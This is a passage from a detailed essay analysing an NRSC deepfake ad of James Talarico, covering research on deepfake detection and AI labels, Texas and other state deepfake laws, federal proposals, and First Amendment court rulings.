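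Barari and colleagues found some of this doubt in a second experiment, in which the same participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. One real clip showed Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election. Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed it was authentic. For a real clip of Donald Trump urging caution about Covid, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. People's party affected their judgment of real videos more than of deepfakes. In the Irish experiment, too, a third of participants wrongly marked a true story as false.

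Politicians can benefit from such doubt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found across several studies that public figures may gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals about them are fake, an effect called the "liar's dividend". But these claims worked less well against video than against text. In 2024, at least, people still trusted video enough to make denial difficult, which is somewhat reassuring on Persily's main point. Better fakes could change that, and nobody has directly compared the harm from false denials with the harm from deepfakes, so calling false denials the main harm remains a judgment.

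Talarico did not try to collect this dividend, though he could have suggested that his old posts were as fake as the video. The posts were text, the easier kind of evidence to deny, and the NRSC had just made a deepfake of him speaking them.

Weissman's message carries some of the same risk. A voter who believes there is no realistic way to recognize a deepfake has just as much reason to doubt a genuine recording, including one of a politician taking a bribe. Telling voters that many people will miss a deepfake, and that they should therefore check who posted a video, would be closer to the evidence and damage trust in real video less.

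### A scrolling voter and a real quotation

Laboratory tests differ from a social media feed in ways that could make the ad seem either less or more deceptive than it was. Participants who know they are looking for fakes are more suspicious than people casually scrolling on their phones, so the tests probably overstate how many voters would recognize the deepfake. But researchers also choose the video and pay or ask people to watch it. In a feed, most users can swipe past an attack ad within seconds, and those who stay may see replies pointing out that it is AI. Barari and colleagues imitated a feed, and Amacher and colleagues concealed what they were testing, but neither study could reproduce the months of statements from the targeted candidate, his opponents and the press that voters hear during a campaign.

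None of these experiments used a fake quite like the NRSC's, either. The Warren, Pelosi and Irish deepfakes showed politicians saying or doing things they never had, so anyone who believed them formed a false belief about the politician. A viewer who thought the March ad was real would correctly believe that Talarico wrote the posts, but would also wrongly believe that he had recently read them to a camera and was delighted with them. An accuracy score does not measure the true belief separately from the false ones.

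Real quotations probably make a fake harder to spot. In the eight-clip test, 89% of participants correctly identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% caught one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. Viewers seem to judge a clip by whether the person would plausibly say such a thing, and Talarico had already said most of what he says in the March ad. Anyone who remembered the posts from Fox News had good reason to believe the video, which mixed invented commentary with the genuine text.

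A fairly simple experiment could measure how much the deepfake added. Researchers would show one group of Texans screenshots of the five posts with their dates, a second group a deepfake of Talarico reading only the posts, and a third group the ad as the NRSC released it. They would then ask everyone what they thought of Talarico and what they believed he had said. Comparing the first two groups would test Farid's view that seeing the candidate read the tweets "lands differently", and comparing the last two would show how much the 30 invented words changed viewers' answers.

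## Whether the "AI generated" label was enough

The NRSC labeled the March ad as AI-generated, and Weissman's claim that voters had no realistic way to know it was fake depends on dismissing that label. According to Dale, the words "AI GENERATED" appear soon after the ad begins, in small text in the bottom right corner above the NRSC's logo, for about three seconds. As the fake Talarico speaks, the words stay in that corner for more than a minute, but in even smaller and fainter text. The slightly larger and darker version returns for the final five seconds.

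The more legible label is on screen for about eight of the ad's 85 seconds, and the NRSC used the fainter one for most of the fake Talarico's performance. Someone who watched only ten seconds from the middle would see a lifelike Talarico in a blazer, reading or admiring a post, with only the faint text to show that he was not real. That viewer would also miss the narrator, who calls the video a "dramatic reading" only at the beginning and end.

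Keeping the label up for so long helped when people reposted excerpts of the ad, because the excerpts would usually include the label, at least in its fainter form. Other campaigns in the Texas primary disclosed less. Paxton's video of Cornyn dancing with Crockett disclosed the use of AI only in small text at the end, so a clip from the middle would carry no notice. Cornyn's "show dog" ad had no AI disclosure.

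### Three views of the label

In Public Citizen's statement on the day of the ad, Weissman said the label was "sort of like an admission of wrongdoing, more than an effort at transparency". He seems to have meant that the NRSC knew it ought to tell viewers and then made sure that few of them would notice. The layout gives him some support, since the committee had a more readable version of the same two words but didn't show it while the fake Talarico spoke. But the layout doesn't prove a motive. Advertisers shrink most of their fine print, and they have a financial reason to shrink AI labels in particular, because prominent ones can make viewers trust an ad less.

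Farid objected on practical grounds. He told Dale that the average person "doom scrolling" on X or YouTube would not notice such a faint, small font, and added, "I didn't notice when I first looked at the video". This is only one person's experience, but Farid studies fakes for a living and was giving a reporter his opinion of this one. (Someone who already knows that a video is fake has less reason to look for a label, so his miss may say a little less about other viewers than it seems to.)

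Sarah Kreps of Cornell was more positive. She told Dale that campaigns seemed to be treating synthetic media less as a covert tool and more as one they could use "openly as long as viewers are told what they're seeing". She was describing a trend rather than defending the font size. Dale responded in his article that it was debatable whether such small text was truly open.

The trend was also weaker than Kreps suggested. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of those ads did not disclose their use of AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) also presents evidence of non-disclosure alongside growing use, but suggests that labels might become more common as candidates try to get ahead of enforcement or avoid a public backlash. The NRSC met a low standard by being more open than many advertisers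 in 2026.

### What happens when people do see a warning

A bigger, darker label would address Farid's complaint, but the ad might still work, because a video can influence people even when they know it is fake.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested a warning much harder to miss than the NRSC's label. In the second experiment, American participants watched a one-minute deepfake of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely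 not) to +3 (definitely yes).

The average rating was 2.14 among unwarned viewers of the deepfake, 0.62 among warned viewers and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. However, 47% of warned viewers still judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 86.5% of unwarned viewers.

Only some of those people had disbelieved the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning agreed afterward that the video was a deepfake, but more than half of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In a third experiment, British participants watched an AI-generated vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Half of those who had read the warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the influencer had eaten meat.

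This may be less irrational than it looks. Carter was fictional, and participants had almost nothing besides the confession to judge him by, whereas Talarico was a real candidate whose record voters could look up. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out that some participants took the confession as part of a story they were supposed to accept. The groups were also small, and only 34 people in the second experiment saw the deepfake after the specific warning.

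*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. The deepfake showed a podcast guest accusing a fictional local politician of a hit-and-run. A warning shown for at least five seconds before the video made people less inclined to think the politician guilty, but they were still more inclined to think so than people who had not seen the video. Combining the warning with a voiceover saying that the guest had fraud convictions cut the deepfake's effect by only about half.

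Spearing and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier research on corrections. People who learn that part of a story is false may keep using that part because they have nothing to replace it with. In the March ad, the missing piece would be Talarico's present opinion of his posts. A viewer who reads "AI generated" learns that nobody filmed him delighting in the posts, but not what he thinks of them now. Including his remark to The New York Times that he would probably have phrased them differently would address this better than printing the label in a larger font.

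Both experiments concern what people believe, while Cailin O'Connor's point to Axios was about feelings, which can stay negative after a viewer recognizes a video as synthetic. Clark and Lewandowsky came closest to measuring feelings in their first experiment, when they asked whether Carter was suitable for a public position. People who had read the warning before the deepfake rated him considerably less suitable than the control group did. Suitability is a judgment rather than an emotion, but rating it is much closer to what a voter does with a Senate candidate than judging whether a bribe took place.

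The Pelosi and Buma experiment, which Petrova described, supports O'Connor more directly because both politicians' reputations suffered even though most viewers doubted the videos. Giving viewers a general lesson in spotting false news before the video had almost no measurable effect. But the damage was short-lived, so O'Connor's point is better established for the hours after someone sees an ad than for a vote eight months later.

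There is also a little evidence from brain recordings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that labeling faces as AI-generated did not change the late positive potential, an electrical brain response that researchers use as a sign of emotional processing. The paper counts this in favor of labels, arguing that they give people information to weigh without working on their emotions. For the target of an attack ad, this would be a drawback, because the label would also leave viewers' negative emotions in place. The finding is weak evidence about such ads, however, because the participants were looking at faces, not at a politician saying something they disliked.

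### Who pays for a label

The experiments so far suggest that a clear label would have helped Talarico somewhat. Other researchers have studied how a label affects the people who made the ad, and their results may explain why the NRSC made its label so small.

Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people ads for fictional candidates in county commission races. Some ads carried the label Michigan requires, some carried Florida's, and others had none. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, about a thousand people took part, and those who saw a label said they would be more likely to flag or report the ad.

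The attack ads surprised Brennen most, he said in an interview for Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Viewers in the experiment rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label. Adding one significantly lowered their rating of the attacker but did not change their opinion of the target. This is a backlash effect, in which an attack ad reduces support for the attacker or increases support for the target, though only the first happened here.

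The penalty was small, partly because many viewers didn't notice the labels. Viewers mainly penalized candidates of their own party or of no party, because they already rated the other party's candidates so low that a label could hardly lower the ratings further. For the NRSC this would mean losing some goodwill among Republicans, the voters most likely to enjoy the ad. Brennen thought even small losses like this could matter, because political ads rarely change anyone's choice of candidate but can affect turnout and fundraising on the advertiser's own side.

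It is less clear that the NRSC would have faced this penalty in March. In Brennen's experiment, the attacker was a candidate whom viewers could rate lower. The NRSC was not on any ballot, and Texas Republicans did not yet have a nominee. Someone annoyed by the ad might have blamed Cornyn or Paxton, as Talarico's own spokesperson did, or might have forgotten by November who made it.

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade group for the people who make campaign ads, has studied the same penalty. Its foundation made two versions of an ad in which a candidate in a mock mayoral election promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. One version used no AI-generated content, while the other used the same script but had AI generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different respondents saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been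 manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

Approval of the message "declined sharply" as soon as the disclaimer appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers paid closer attention and became more skeptical, and the foundation called the disclaimer a "cognitive speed bump". The disclaimer also reduced trust in the version that contained no AI, so viewers were reacting at least partly to the disclaimer itself. People more familiar with the technology were less likely to lose trust.

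Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust, while many viewers did not notice those in smaller type. This is the closest thing to a test of the NRSC's label, and it supports Farid's position. It also shows that small text lets a campaign disclose its use of AI while avoiding most of the resulting loss of trust.

The consultants had a stake in this result, since their members would have to label their ads. AAPC (2025) had already named the project "The Disclaimer Effect" when announcing it, and said there was "no data" on whether label laws increase transparency or erode trust. Brennen had discussed his results on that subject a year earlier. His university team also found a penalty, which makes the consultants' finding more believable, but "sharply" is hard to interpret because Campaigns & Elections gives neither a sample size nor a percentage.

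The elections site FiftyPlusOne applied the consultants' finding to Talarico in June, after Citizens for Sanity released the singing deepfake. In *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), it argues that such an ad may make voters more skeptical that Talarico loves gender transitions for minors, which might make it harder for a more credible ad to persuade them of this later. That claim is false, but with the March ad, the doubt would also spread to five posts that Talarico really wrote.

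Clark and Lewandowsky found that a deepfake warning can make viewers doubt a genuine video. When they put the warning before a genuine video of an actor playing Carter as he confessed, the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. Talarico did write about "radicalized white men", but a voter who sees a large "AI GENERATED" label might conclude that he didn't. That voter would be no better informed than one who believes he said "so true", a comment invented for the ad.

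AI labels have been less of a worry for makers of ordinary commercials. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* describes a test of four video ad labels on 900 Americans: text in the first three seconds, text in seconds four to six, text throughout and an icon throughout. The researchers concluded that for well-made ads, disclosure was not the threat the industry had assumed.

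### Why the results disagree

These studies seem to reach three different conclusions: a label sharply reduces approval of an ad, slightly hurts the sponsor, or does no harm. A warning helped Carter, the man in the deepfake, but Brennen's labels did not help the candidates under attack.

Visibility explains part of this. Clark and Lewandowsky put their warning before the video, and Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen, so nearly everyone would have read it. Brennen's labels were in the ads, where many people overlooked them, and their effects were small. Spearing and colleagues caution that real labels are often subtle and so may work less well than theirs did. But of these groups, only the consultants' foundation is reported to have varied type size within a single experiment. The other studies also differ from one another in their videos, participants and questions.

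The size of the labels cannot explain why the commercial test found no harm, because two of the four stayed up for the whole ad. The kind of ad is a likelier reason. Someone can see that AI made the pictures in a soft drink ad and still want the drink just as much, but a candidate who uses a synthetic face has a harder time winning trust. A label could also make viewers see the sponsor as less honest without affecting the ad's "performance".

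Labels probably did not help the attacked candidates in Brennen's ads simply because there was little harm to undo. Viewers of the unlabeled ads rated attacker and target about the same, which suggests that the ads had done the target little harm in particular. Carter's confession had hurt him badly, so there was much more for a warning to undo. If the March ad worked more like Brennen's ads than like a taped confession, a better label would have helped Talarico very little.

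Whether a label seems to work can depend on what researchers measure, even within one experiment. Clark and Lewandowsky gave some participants only a general reminder that deepfake videos exist. It did not make them more likely to think that the Carter deepfake was fake, so it failed by that measure. Yet their average rating of his guilt was 0.73, almost as low as after the specific warning. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly reports that labels made people think content about a universal basic income was less accurate but did not change their support for the policy. Labels will tend to look effective if researchers measure belief but may not if they measure policy support, and neither is quite the same as a vote.

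The wording of a label also matters. The Michigan label in Brennen's experiment says that a video "has been manipulated" and shows speech or conduct "that did not occur", but does not mention AI. The Florida label says that the video was created "in whole or in part" with generative AI, with no reference to manipulation. People who saw the Michigan label tended to guess that the video had been made with ordinary editing. Brennen found clear differences between the two labels but did not think anyone yet knew the best wording. "AI GENERATED" is closer to the Florida label because it identifies the technology without indicating that the video shows Talarico saying things he did not say.

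### What an adequate label would have to tell viewers

A larger, darker "AI GENERATED" label shown throughout the ad would have been better than the NRSC's. More people would have noticed it, and the experiments with clear warnings suggest that some of them would have discounted what they saw. But they still couldn't have told which words came from the posts and which were invented commentary.

The *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* from AAPC, the consultants' trade group, makes much the same criticism of generic labels. It argues that "AI-generated content" does not help voters tell what is real, and recommends more specific terms, such as "synthetic voice" for audio in which the words may be the speaker's own but the recording is not. That term describes the five posts well, and with the dates added it would have answered most of Farid's concern about them. The framework also asks for disclosures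 that are prominent and that survive resharing. The NRSC's label was not prominent, though it would probably survive resharing.

Under the framework, no disclosure makes the invented commentary acceptable. The framework lists synthetic audio of "words the opponent never said" among the things consultants should not distribute. It comes from a trade group that represents political ad makers and dislikes mandatory AI labels, so it is hard to dismiss as squeamishness about attack ads. An NRSC defender could reply that "so true" is commentary and not a factual claim. But the ad attributes that commentary to Talarico, which is a factual claim.

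An accurate label for the whole ad would have to read something like "AI voice and image. Talarico wrote the posts but did not make the other remarks." The NRSC would not have needed the second sentence if it had cut 30 words from the script.

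## The demand that such ads be illegal

Common Dreams put "This Should Be Illegal" in quotation marks at the top of its March article, but nobody quoted in the article says it. The phrase may come from an X post by Micah Erfan that the article embedded. Weissman, the article's main critic of the ad, wanted the NRSC to take the video down and did not call it a crime.

The demand that such ads be illegal implies that this one was legal, and it almost certainly was. A new law might not have been able to stop it, because judges have been skeptical of laws against false political speech and most of what the fake Talarico says is real quotation.

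### Who asked for a law

Andy Kim, a US senator from New Jersey, responded most directly among Democratic officeholders. Dale reported that Kim called such deepfakes "dangerous and wrong" on X and asked for protections "not just for politics, but for all Americans that could be targeted". Kim named no bill and did not say whether he wanted a ban, a label or a right to sue. A law protecting everyone would have to cover much more than campaign ads, including faked nudes and cloned voices. Congress might still find it easier to defend than a law that mainly protects politicians.

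Neither Dale nor Reuters quoted another Democratic officeholder calling for legislation that month. The party was not ideally placed to lead such calls, since Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had been posting AI videos of Trump.

Dade Phelan, a Republican former speaker of the Texas House, had written a bill to require labels on AI ads. "I get duped. We all do now," he said in Isaac Yu's *Why so many Texas campaign ads use AI despite deepfake ban* (2026), a Houston Chronicle newsletter that came out two days after the ad. Phelan thought it was "just a matter of time" before such an ad flipped an election.

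The demand became more explicit in June, after Citizens for Sanity released its singing deepfake. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz wanted to make "undisclosed AI political advertising illegal yesterday", according to a second article by Common Dreams (2026). A ban on undisclosed ads would not cover the March ad, which had a faint label. The same article quoted Frank DeVito, a lawyer at the conservative Napa Legal Institute, who called Talarico "awful" but said that using AI to show an opponent saying what he did not say "is not good". DeVito did not propose a law against the practice.

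### Texas's 2019 law, applied to the ad

Texas was the first state to make political deepfakes a crime. Section 255.004 of the state's *Election Code* makes it an offense to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication or distribution "within 30 days of an election" with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The code defines a deepfake as a video, "created with the intent to deceive", that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail.

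The March ad easily meets part of this definition. The video shows Talarico reading his posts to a camera in front of a Texas flag, which he never did. Although he wrote the posts, the reading is still an action that did not occur. The NRSC's purpose is also clear, since it exists to elect Republicans to the Senate.

Intent to deceive would be much harder to prove. Public Citizen said the video "appears intentionally designed to deceive voters", and a prosecutor could point to the faint label and the invented commentary. But the NRSC would answer that it put its logo and the words "AI GENERATED" on the screen, and that a narrator announced a "dramatic reading". A jury probably wouldn't reject that explanation beyond a reasonable doubt, as a conviction would require.

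The case would fail on timing anyway. The law applies "within 30 days of an election", which both Dale and Tuquero take to mean the month before a vote. The NRSC posted the ad 237 days before the November election and 76 days before the Republican runoff, in which Talarico was not a candidate. Read very literally, the law might cover the ad, which came eight days after the Texas primary, but nobody can influence an election that is already over.

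The other obstacle is that Talarico was running for federal office. Common Dreams and Yu both report that the law is limited to state races, while Dale mentions only the 30-day window. The election code supports Common Dreams and Yu, because the deepfake offense is in Title 15, which "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government", according to the provision reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006*. A Texas Ethics Commission rule, *Texas Regulations § 20.11 Federal Candidates and Officeholders*, likewise excludes federal candidates from the laws the commission enforces.

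The better reading is that the Texas law does not cover Senate races, but the text is less clear than "state races only" suggests. Both provisions exempt federal candidates, but the NRSC is a party committee. A determined prosecutor could argue that the exemption protected Cornyn and Paxton but not an outside group attacking Talarico. That reading would make the same video legal for a candidate and criminal for the committee supporting him. It would also invite a challenge under federal campaign law, which overrides many state rules on federal elections.

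### Talarico's own bill, and two others that failed

Texas lawmakers, including Talarico, had tried to widen the law before the ad came out. In 2025, as a state representative, he filed *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have removed the 30-day window and created a lesser offense for altered still images.

Under Talarico's bill, someone accused over an altered image could avoid conviction by showing that it carried "a clear label stating that the image is altered", but the bill gave no such defense for videos. It also exempted satirical images but not satirical videos. The NRSC's label therefore would not have been a complete defense, though the committee could still have used it as evidence that it did not intend to deceive. The bill kept the existing exclusion for federal candidates, so it would not have helped Talarico in the race he entered later that year.

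The Texas Senate took up a similar proposal, SB 893. Adrian Shelley, Public Citizen's Texas director, supported it in *Public Citizen Testimony in Support of SB 893*. He called the 30-day window "arbitrary" because a deepfake can affect an election well before then. He guessed that lawmakers had originally chosen the window because they assumed that anyone who released a deepfake just before a vote probably had bad intentions. The bill's intent requirement, which he presented as new, was mostly moved from the 2019 law's definition of a deepfake.

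Shelley also told the senators that a clear label on an image would show that its creator "did not intend to deceive viewers". A year later, Weissman drew nearly the opposite conclusion, comparing the NRSC's label to an admission of wrongdoing. The two statements are compatible only if a label has to be clear to count as evidence of good faith, and a court would have to decide how clear it must be.

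SB 893 passed the Senate on March 24, 2025, and went to the House elections committee on April 9. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, records no later action. In *SB 893*, Texas Policy Research had advised lawmakers to vote against the bill unless they amended it, and scored it negatively on limited government and individual liberty.

Phelan's labeling bill would have required a disclosure on political ads that used AI or substantially altered real images. He had a personal reason for wanting it, since a political mailer had falsely shown him at a Texas House Democratic Caucus event, according to Hoodline's *Fake Hug Mailer Throws Austin Into AI Campaign Chaos* (2026). The bill passed the House but, as The Texas Tribune reported, stalled in the Senate. Hoodline attributes its failure to free-speech concerns, and critics warned that criminal penalties could discourage satire and memes.

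The Senate approved a broader ban and the House approved labels, but neither chamber passed the other's bill. A 2023 Senate bill that would have extended the window to 90 days had also failed. The March ad came out almost five months before even that window would have opened.

### Bans and labeling rules in other states

Counts of state deepfake laws vary. Ilana Beller, who leads Public Citizen's work on AI in state legislatures, told Reuters in late March that 28 states had passed legislation on AI in political ads. Them's *Republicans run bizarre AI deepfake ad showing James Talarico singing* cites a Ballotpedia count of 31 on April 1. The figures are days apart, so they probably reflect different counting rules.

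More importantly, Them describes all 31 as "banning" deepfakes, whereas Beller said that most of the laws she counted focus on disclosure. A ban such as Texas's makes it an offense to publish certain videos, while a disclosure law lets a campaign publish the same videos if it tells viewers about the AI. Under a disclosure law, the NRSC's lawyers would have been arguing about whether the text of the ad's AI label was large enough.

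Public Citizen backed a criminal ban in Texas, but in Vermont Beller argued for a labeling rule. Her slides, *In Support of S. 23* (2025), describe a bill against distributing unlabeled deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. The label would have to be "very clear and prominent", and the rule would apply to anyone, including influencers, who knowingly circulated a deepfake. The person depicted could ask a court to order the video's removal, which would matter more to a candidate than a misdemeanor trial after the election.

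Vermont's approach addresses a gap that Reuters describes in many existing laws, which cover campaigns but not ordinary social media users who spread the videos. But it still applies only during a set period before an election. California's ban, which a court has since struck down, began 120 days before an election, and the March ad would have fallen outside that period too. Lawmakers designed these limits with fakes in mind that appear too late for anyone to correct, the danger Public Citizen itself stressed to the FEC in 2023.

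### Public Citizen's petition to the FEC

Common Dreams reported that Public Citizen wanted the FEC to treat deceptive AI in federal elections as "fraudulent misrepresentation", and wanted Congress to ban the practice and require prominent labels on AI-generated content.

The first proposal relied on an existing statute. Federal law forbids candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate on a matter that damages that candidate. The classic case is a campaign that sends an embarrassing letter on its rival's letterhead. Public Citizen argued in its 2023 petition that a deepfake does the same thing, because its maker pretends to speak as the opponent.

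The FEC turned down the request for a new rule in September 2024. It instead issued an interpretation, in which it said that the statute is neutral about technology and the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation therefore applies when AI is used. This was better for Public Citizen than a flat refusal, but the group had wanted the FEC to say that deceptive deepfakes of opponents are a form of fraudulent misrepresentation, and the FEC did not go that far.

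The March ad would be a weak test case even on Public Citizen's theory. The statute applies to candidates and their agents, and the NRSC is a party committee that would deny being either. The NRSC also put its logo on the video and posted it from its own account, which makes it hard to argue that it was posing as Talarico's campaign. Public Citizen's whole point is that the fake Talarico speaks in the real one's name, but this misleads viewers about the source only if they don't know who made the video.

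Another federal agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had moved faster. In February 2024, it ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls are illegal, according to the New York State Bar Association. A political consultant who had used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire faced a $6 million FCC fine and state criminal charges. A jury acquitted him of the charges in 2025. The FCC could act because it already regulated robocalls, but it has no comparable power over a video on X.

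### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213 in the Senate, H.R. 5272 in the House). Modern Action's *First Thing*, on a site that matches news stories to bills, says it would prohibit knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or video about federal candidates. Unlike the Texas law, it would clearly apply to a Senate race.

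Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, has promoted a ban on such ads since 2023. That year she gave Fortune (2023) examples of what it would probably cover: a fake image of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, from an ad by Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign, and a deepfake of Elizabeth Warren suggesting restrictions on Republicans voting. She worried that voters would hear candidates "saying things that aren't true" and be unable to tell. Both examples show people doing or saying things they never did or said in any form. The March ad is a harder case, because Talarico had written almost everything the NRSC wanted voters to hear.

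The Senate Rules Committee approved an earlier version in May 2024, together with a bill to require labels on AI political ads, but the full Senate passed neither. The current versions had not become law by the fall of 2026. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* noted in June that campaigns did not have to disclose their use of AI and that Democrats wanted to change this if they won control of Congress. By October 11 advertisers had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated political ads, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026), and election laws were still not keeping pace. Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will lapse.

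Another bill, the NO FAKES Act, comes closer to what Kim asked for. It would give every person a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Its sponsors in the House, the Democrat Madeleine Dean and the Republican María Elvira Salazar, reintroduced it in May 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean's *Dean, Salazar Reintroduce Bill to Protect Americans from AI Deepfakes*. That right would apply whether or not the words were false, so it fits Farid's objection to the ad, and the one Ennis made in June, better than a law about deception does. But earlier versions of the bill exempted commentary, criticism, satire and parody. An attack ad criticizes its target, so the NRSC would have claimed the exemption.

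Congress has shown it can pass a deepfake law when the subject is not politics. In 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which protects people whose intimate images, real or AI-generated, are shared without consent. In *What I didn’t say about Sydney Sweeney*, Klobuchar recounts that she pushed for it with Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas. Cruz has also wanted a ten-year pause on state AI rules. Public Citizen warned senators that the pause would cover state deepfake laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop one version of the pause from a budget bill. The state laws survived, but their supporters were left defending them in Congress as well as in court.

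### What the courts have done to such laws

Opponents of Phelan's approach told the Houston Chronicle that AI ads are clearly fake and no different from other political satire, which the First Amendment protects. That description fits the March ad poorly. Farid called the video hyper-realistic, and parody is usually protected because nobody would take it for fact. But the constitutional case against a ban doesn't depend on the ad being satire.

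In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor. The justices did not agree on one opinion, but a majority refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. Fraud and defamation remain punishable because they involve more than falsehood, such as a specific injury to someone. Two years later a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false campaign claims about ballot questions, reasoning that opponents could answer such claims themselves. Courts generally apply "strict scrutiny" to such laws, under which the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that it restricts no more speech than necessary.

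Texas's own law may fail this test. In *Ex parte Stafford*, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2024), the state's highest criminal court, struck down the provision two paragraphs above the deepfake offense. That provision made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message. John Stafford, a Democratic activist, was accused of sending texts in which he posed as Republican candidates in a local race, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024). The court ruled against the provision partly because it had "no requirement of materiality", in the words of a summary by TDCAA (2024), the association of Texas prosecutors. It could therefore punish a misrepresentation that made no difference to anyone. It also covered accurate messages and had no exception for people reposting them.

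The court did not rule on the deepfake offense, which is narrower in one respect because it requires an intent to deceive. But it has no materiality requirement either. A video that falsely showed a candidate wearing a better suit would fit the definition if its maker intended to deceive viewers. Talarico's bill would not have added a materiality requirement, and it would have extended the law to more speech by removing the time limit.

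The leading case specifically on deepfakes began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos, used a fake Kamala Harris voice to narrate a mock campaign ad in which she calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it. California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that the post should be illegal, and Musk answered, "Parody is legal in America" (Axios, *Deepfakes' parody loophole*, 2024). Two months later Newsom signed a law against materially deceptive election content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and Kohls sued.

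In *Kohls v. Bonta*, John Mendez, a federal district judge in California, blocked most of that law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He objected that the law went well beyond defamation, because a video can hurt someone's electoral prospects without doing any injury for which they could sue, and that it targeted content that harmed candidates but not flattering fakes. He also objected that it allowed parody only with a label in type as large as the largest other text on screen, which would have left no room for the picture in Kohls's video. He thought the state had a less restrictive remedy in letting candidates and their supporters answer the videos.

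He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election videos. That ruling rested instead on Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A third California law from that year, which requires political committees to disclose AI in their ads, was not part of the case. It is the closest to what the NRSC's critics could realistically hope for.

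Minnesota's ban has fared better, though no judge has upheld it. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake near an election without the depicted person's consent, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it. She found that Kohls had no standing to seek an injunction because his videos, which he labeled as parody, were not realistic enough to fall under the law, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. X filed its own challenge in April 2025.

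The free-speech objection to a ban is strongest on the question of who would enforce it. Somebody has to decide during a campaign whether a video about a politician is deceptive or merely unfair, and in Texas that would usually be an elected local prosecutor with a party affiliation. An acquittal after the election would be little use to a campaign that pulled a legitimate ad out of fear. The existing Texas law covers any false "action", so a hostile prosecutor would have many ads to choose from.

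Mendez's faith in counterspeech is open to more doubt. Clark and Lewandowsky found that many people went on relying on a deepfake after an explicit warning, so a correction does not always undo the effect of a fake. If a fake is released the night before an election, there may be no time to correct it. These are good reasons for a narrow law on wholly fabricated videos released late in a campaign, but they do little to justify banning this ad, which newspapers were explaining within a day, almost eight months before the election.

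### Would a lawful ban have covered the March ad?

To have a decent chance in court, a ban would probably have to cover only realistic fakes that their makers knew were materially false and that caused a definite injury. It would also have to allow parody and clearly labeled videos. This is a reasonable guess at the broadest ban that courts would allow, but the lower-court rulings do not guarantee that even this would survive, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with Mendez.

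The first problem with applying such a law to the NRSC is that Talarico wrote the five posts, and a campaign has every right to quote an opponent's embarrassing words. The cuts to the Atlanta thread made the posts more misleading, but a law about AI wouldn't normally cover selective quotation. Such a law could still target the false impression that Talarico sat down and read the posts aloud, and the 30 words of invented commentary.

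In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court considered a psychoanalyst's claim that a journalist had made up quotations from him. The Court held that changing a public figure's words shows knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters their meaning. It also recognized that a made-up quotation can do harm by suggesting "an attitude the speaker does not hold". *Masson* was about defamation, not deepfakes, but a judge deciding whether a fake is materially false would have good reason to draw on it.

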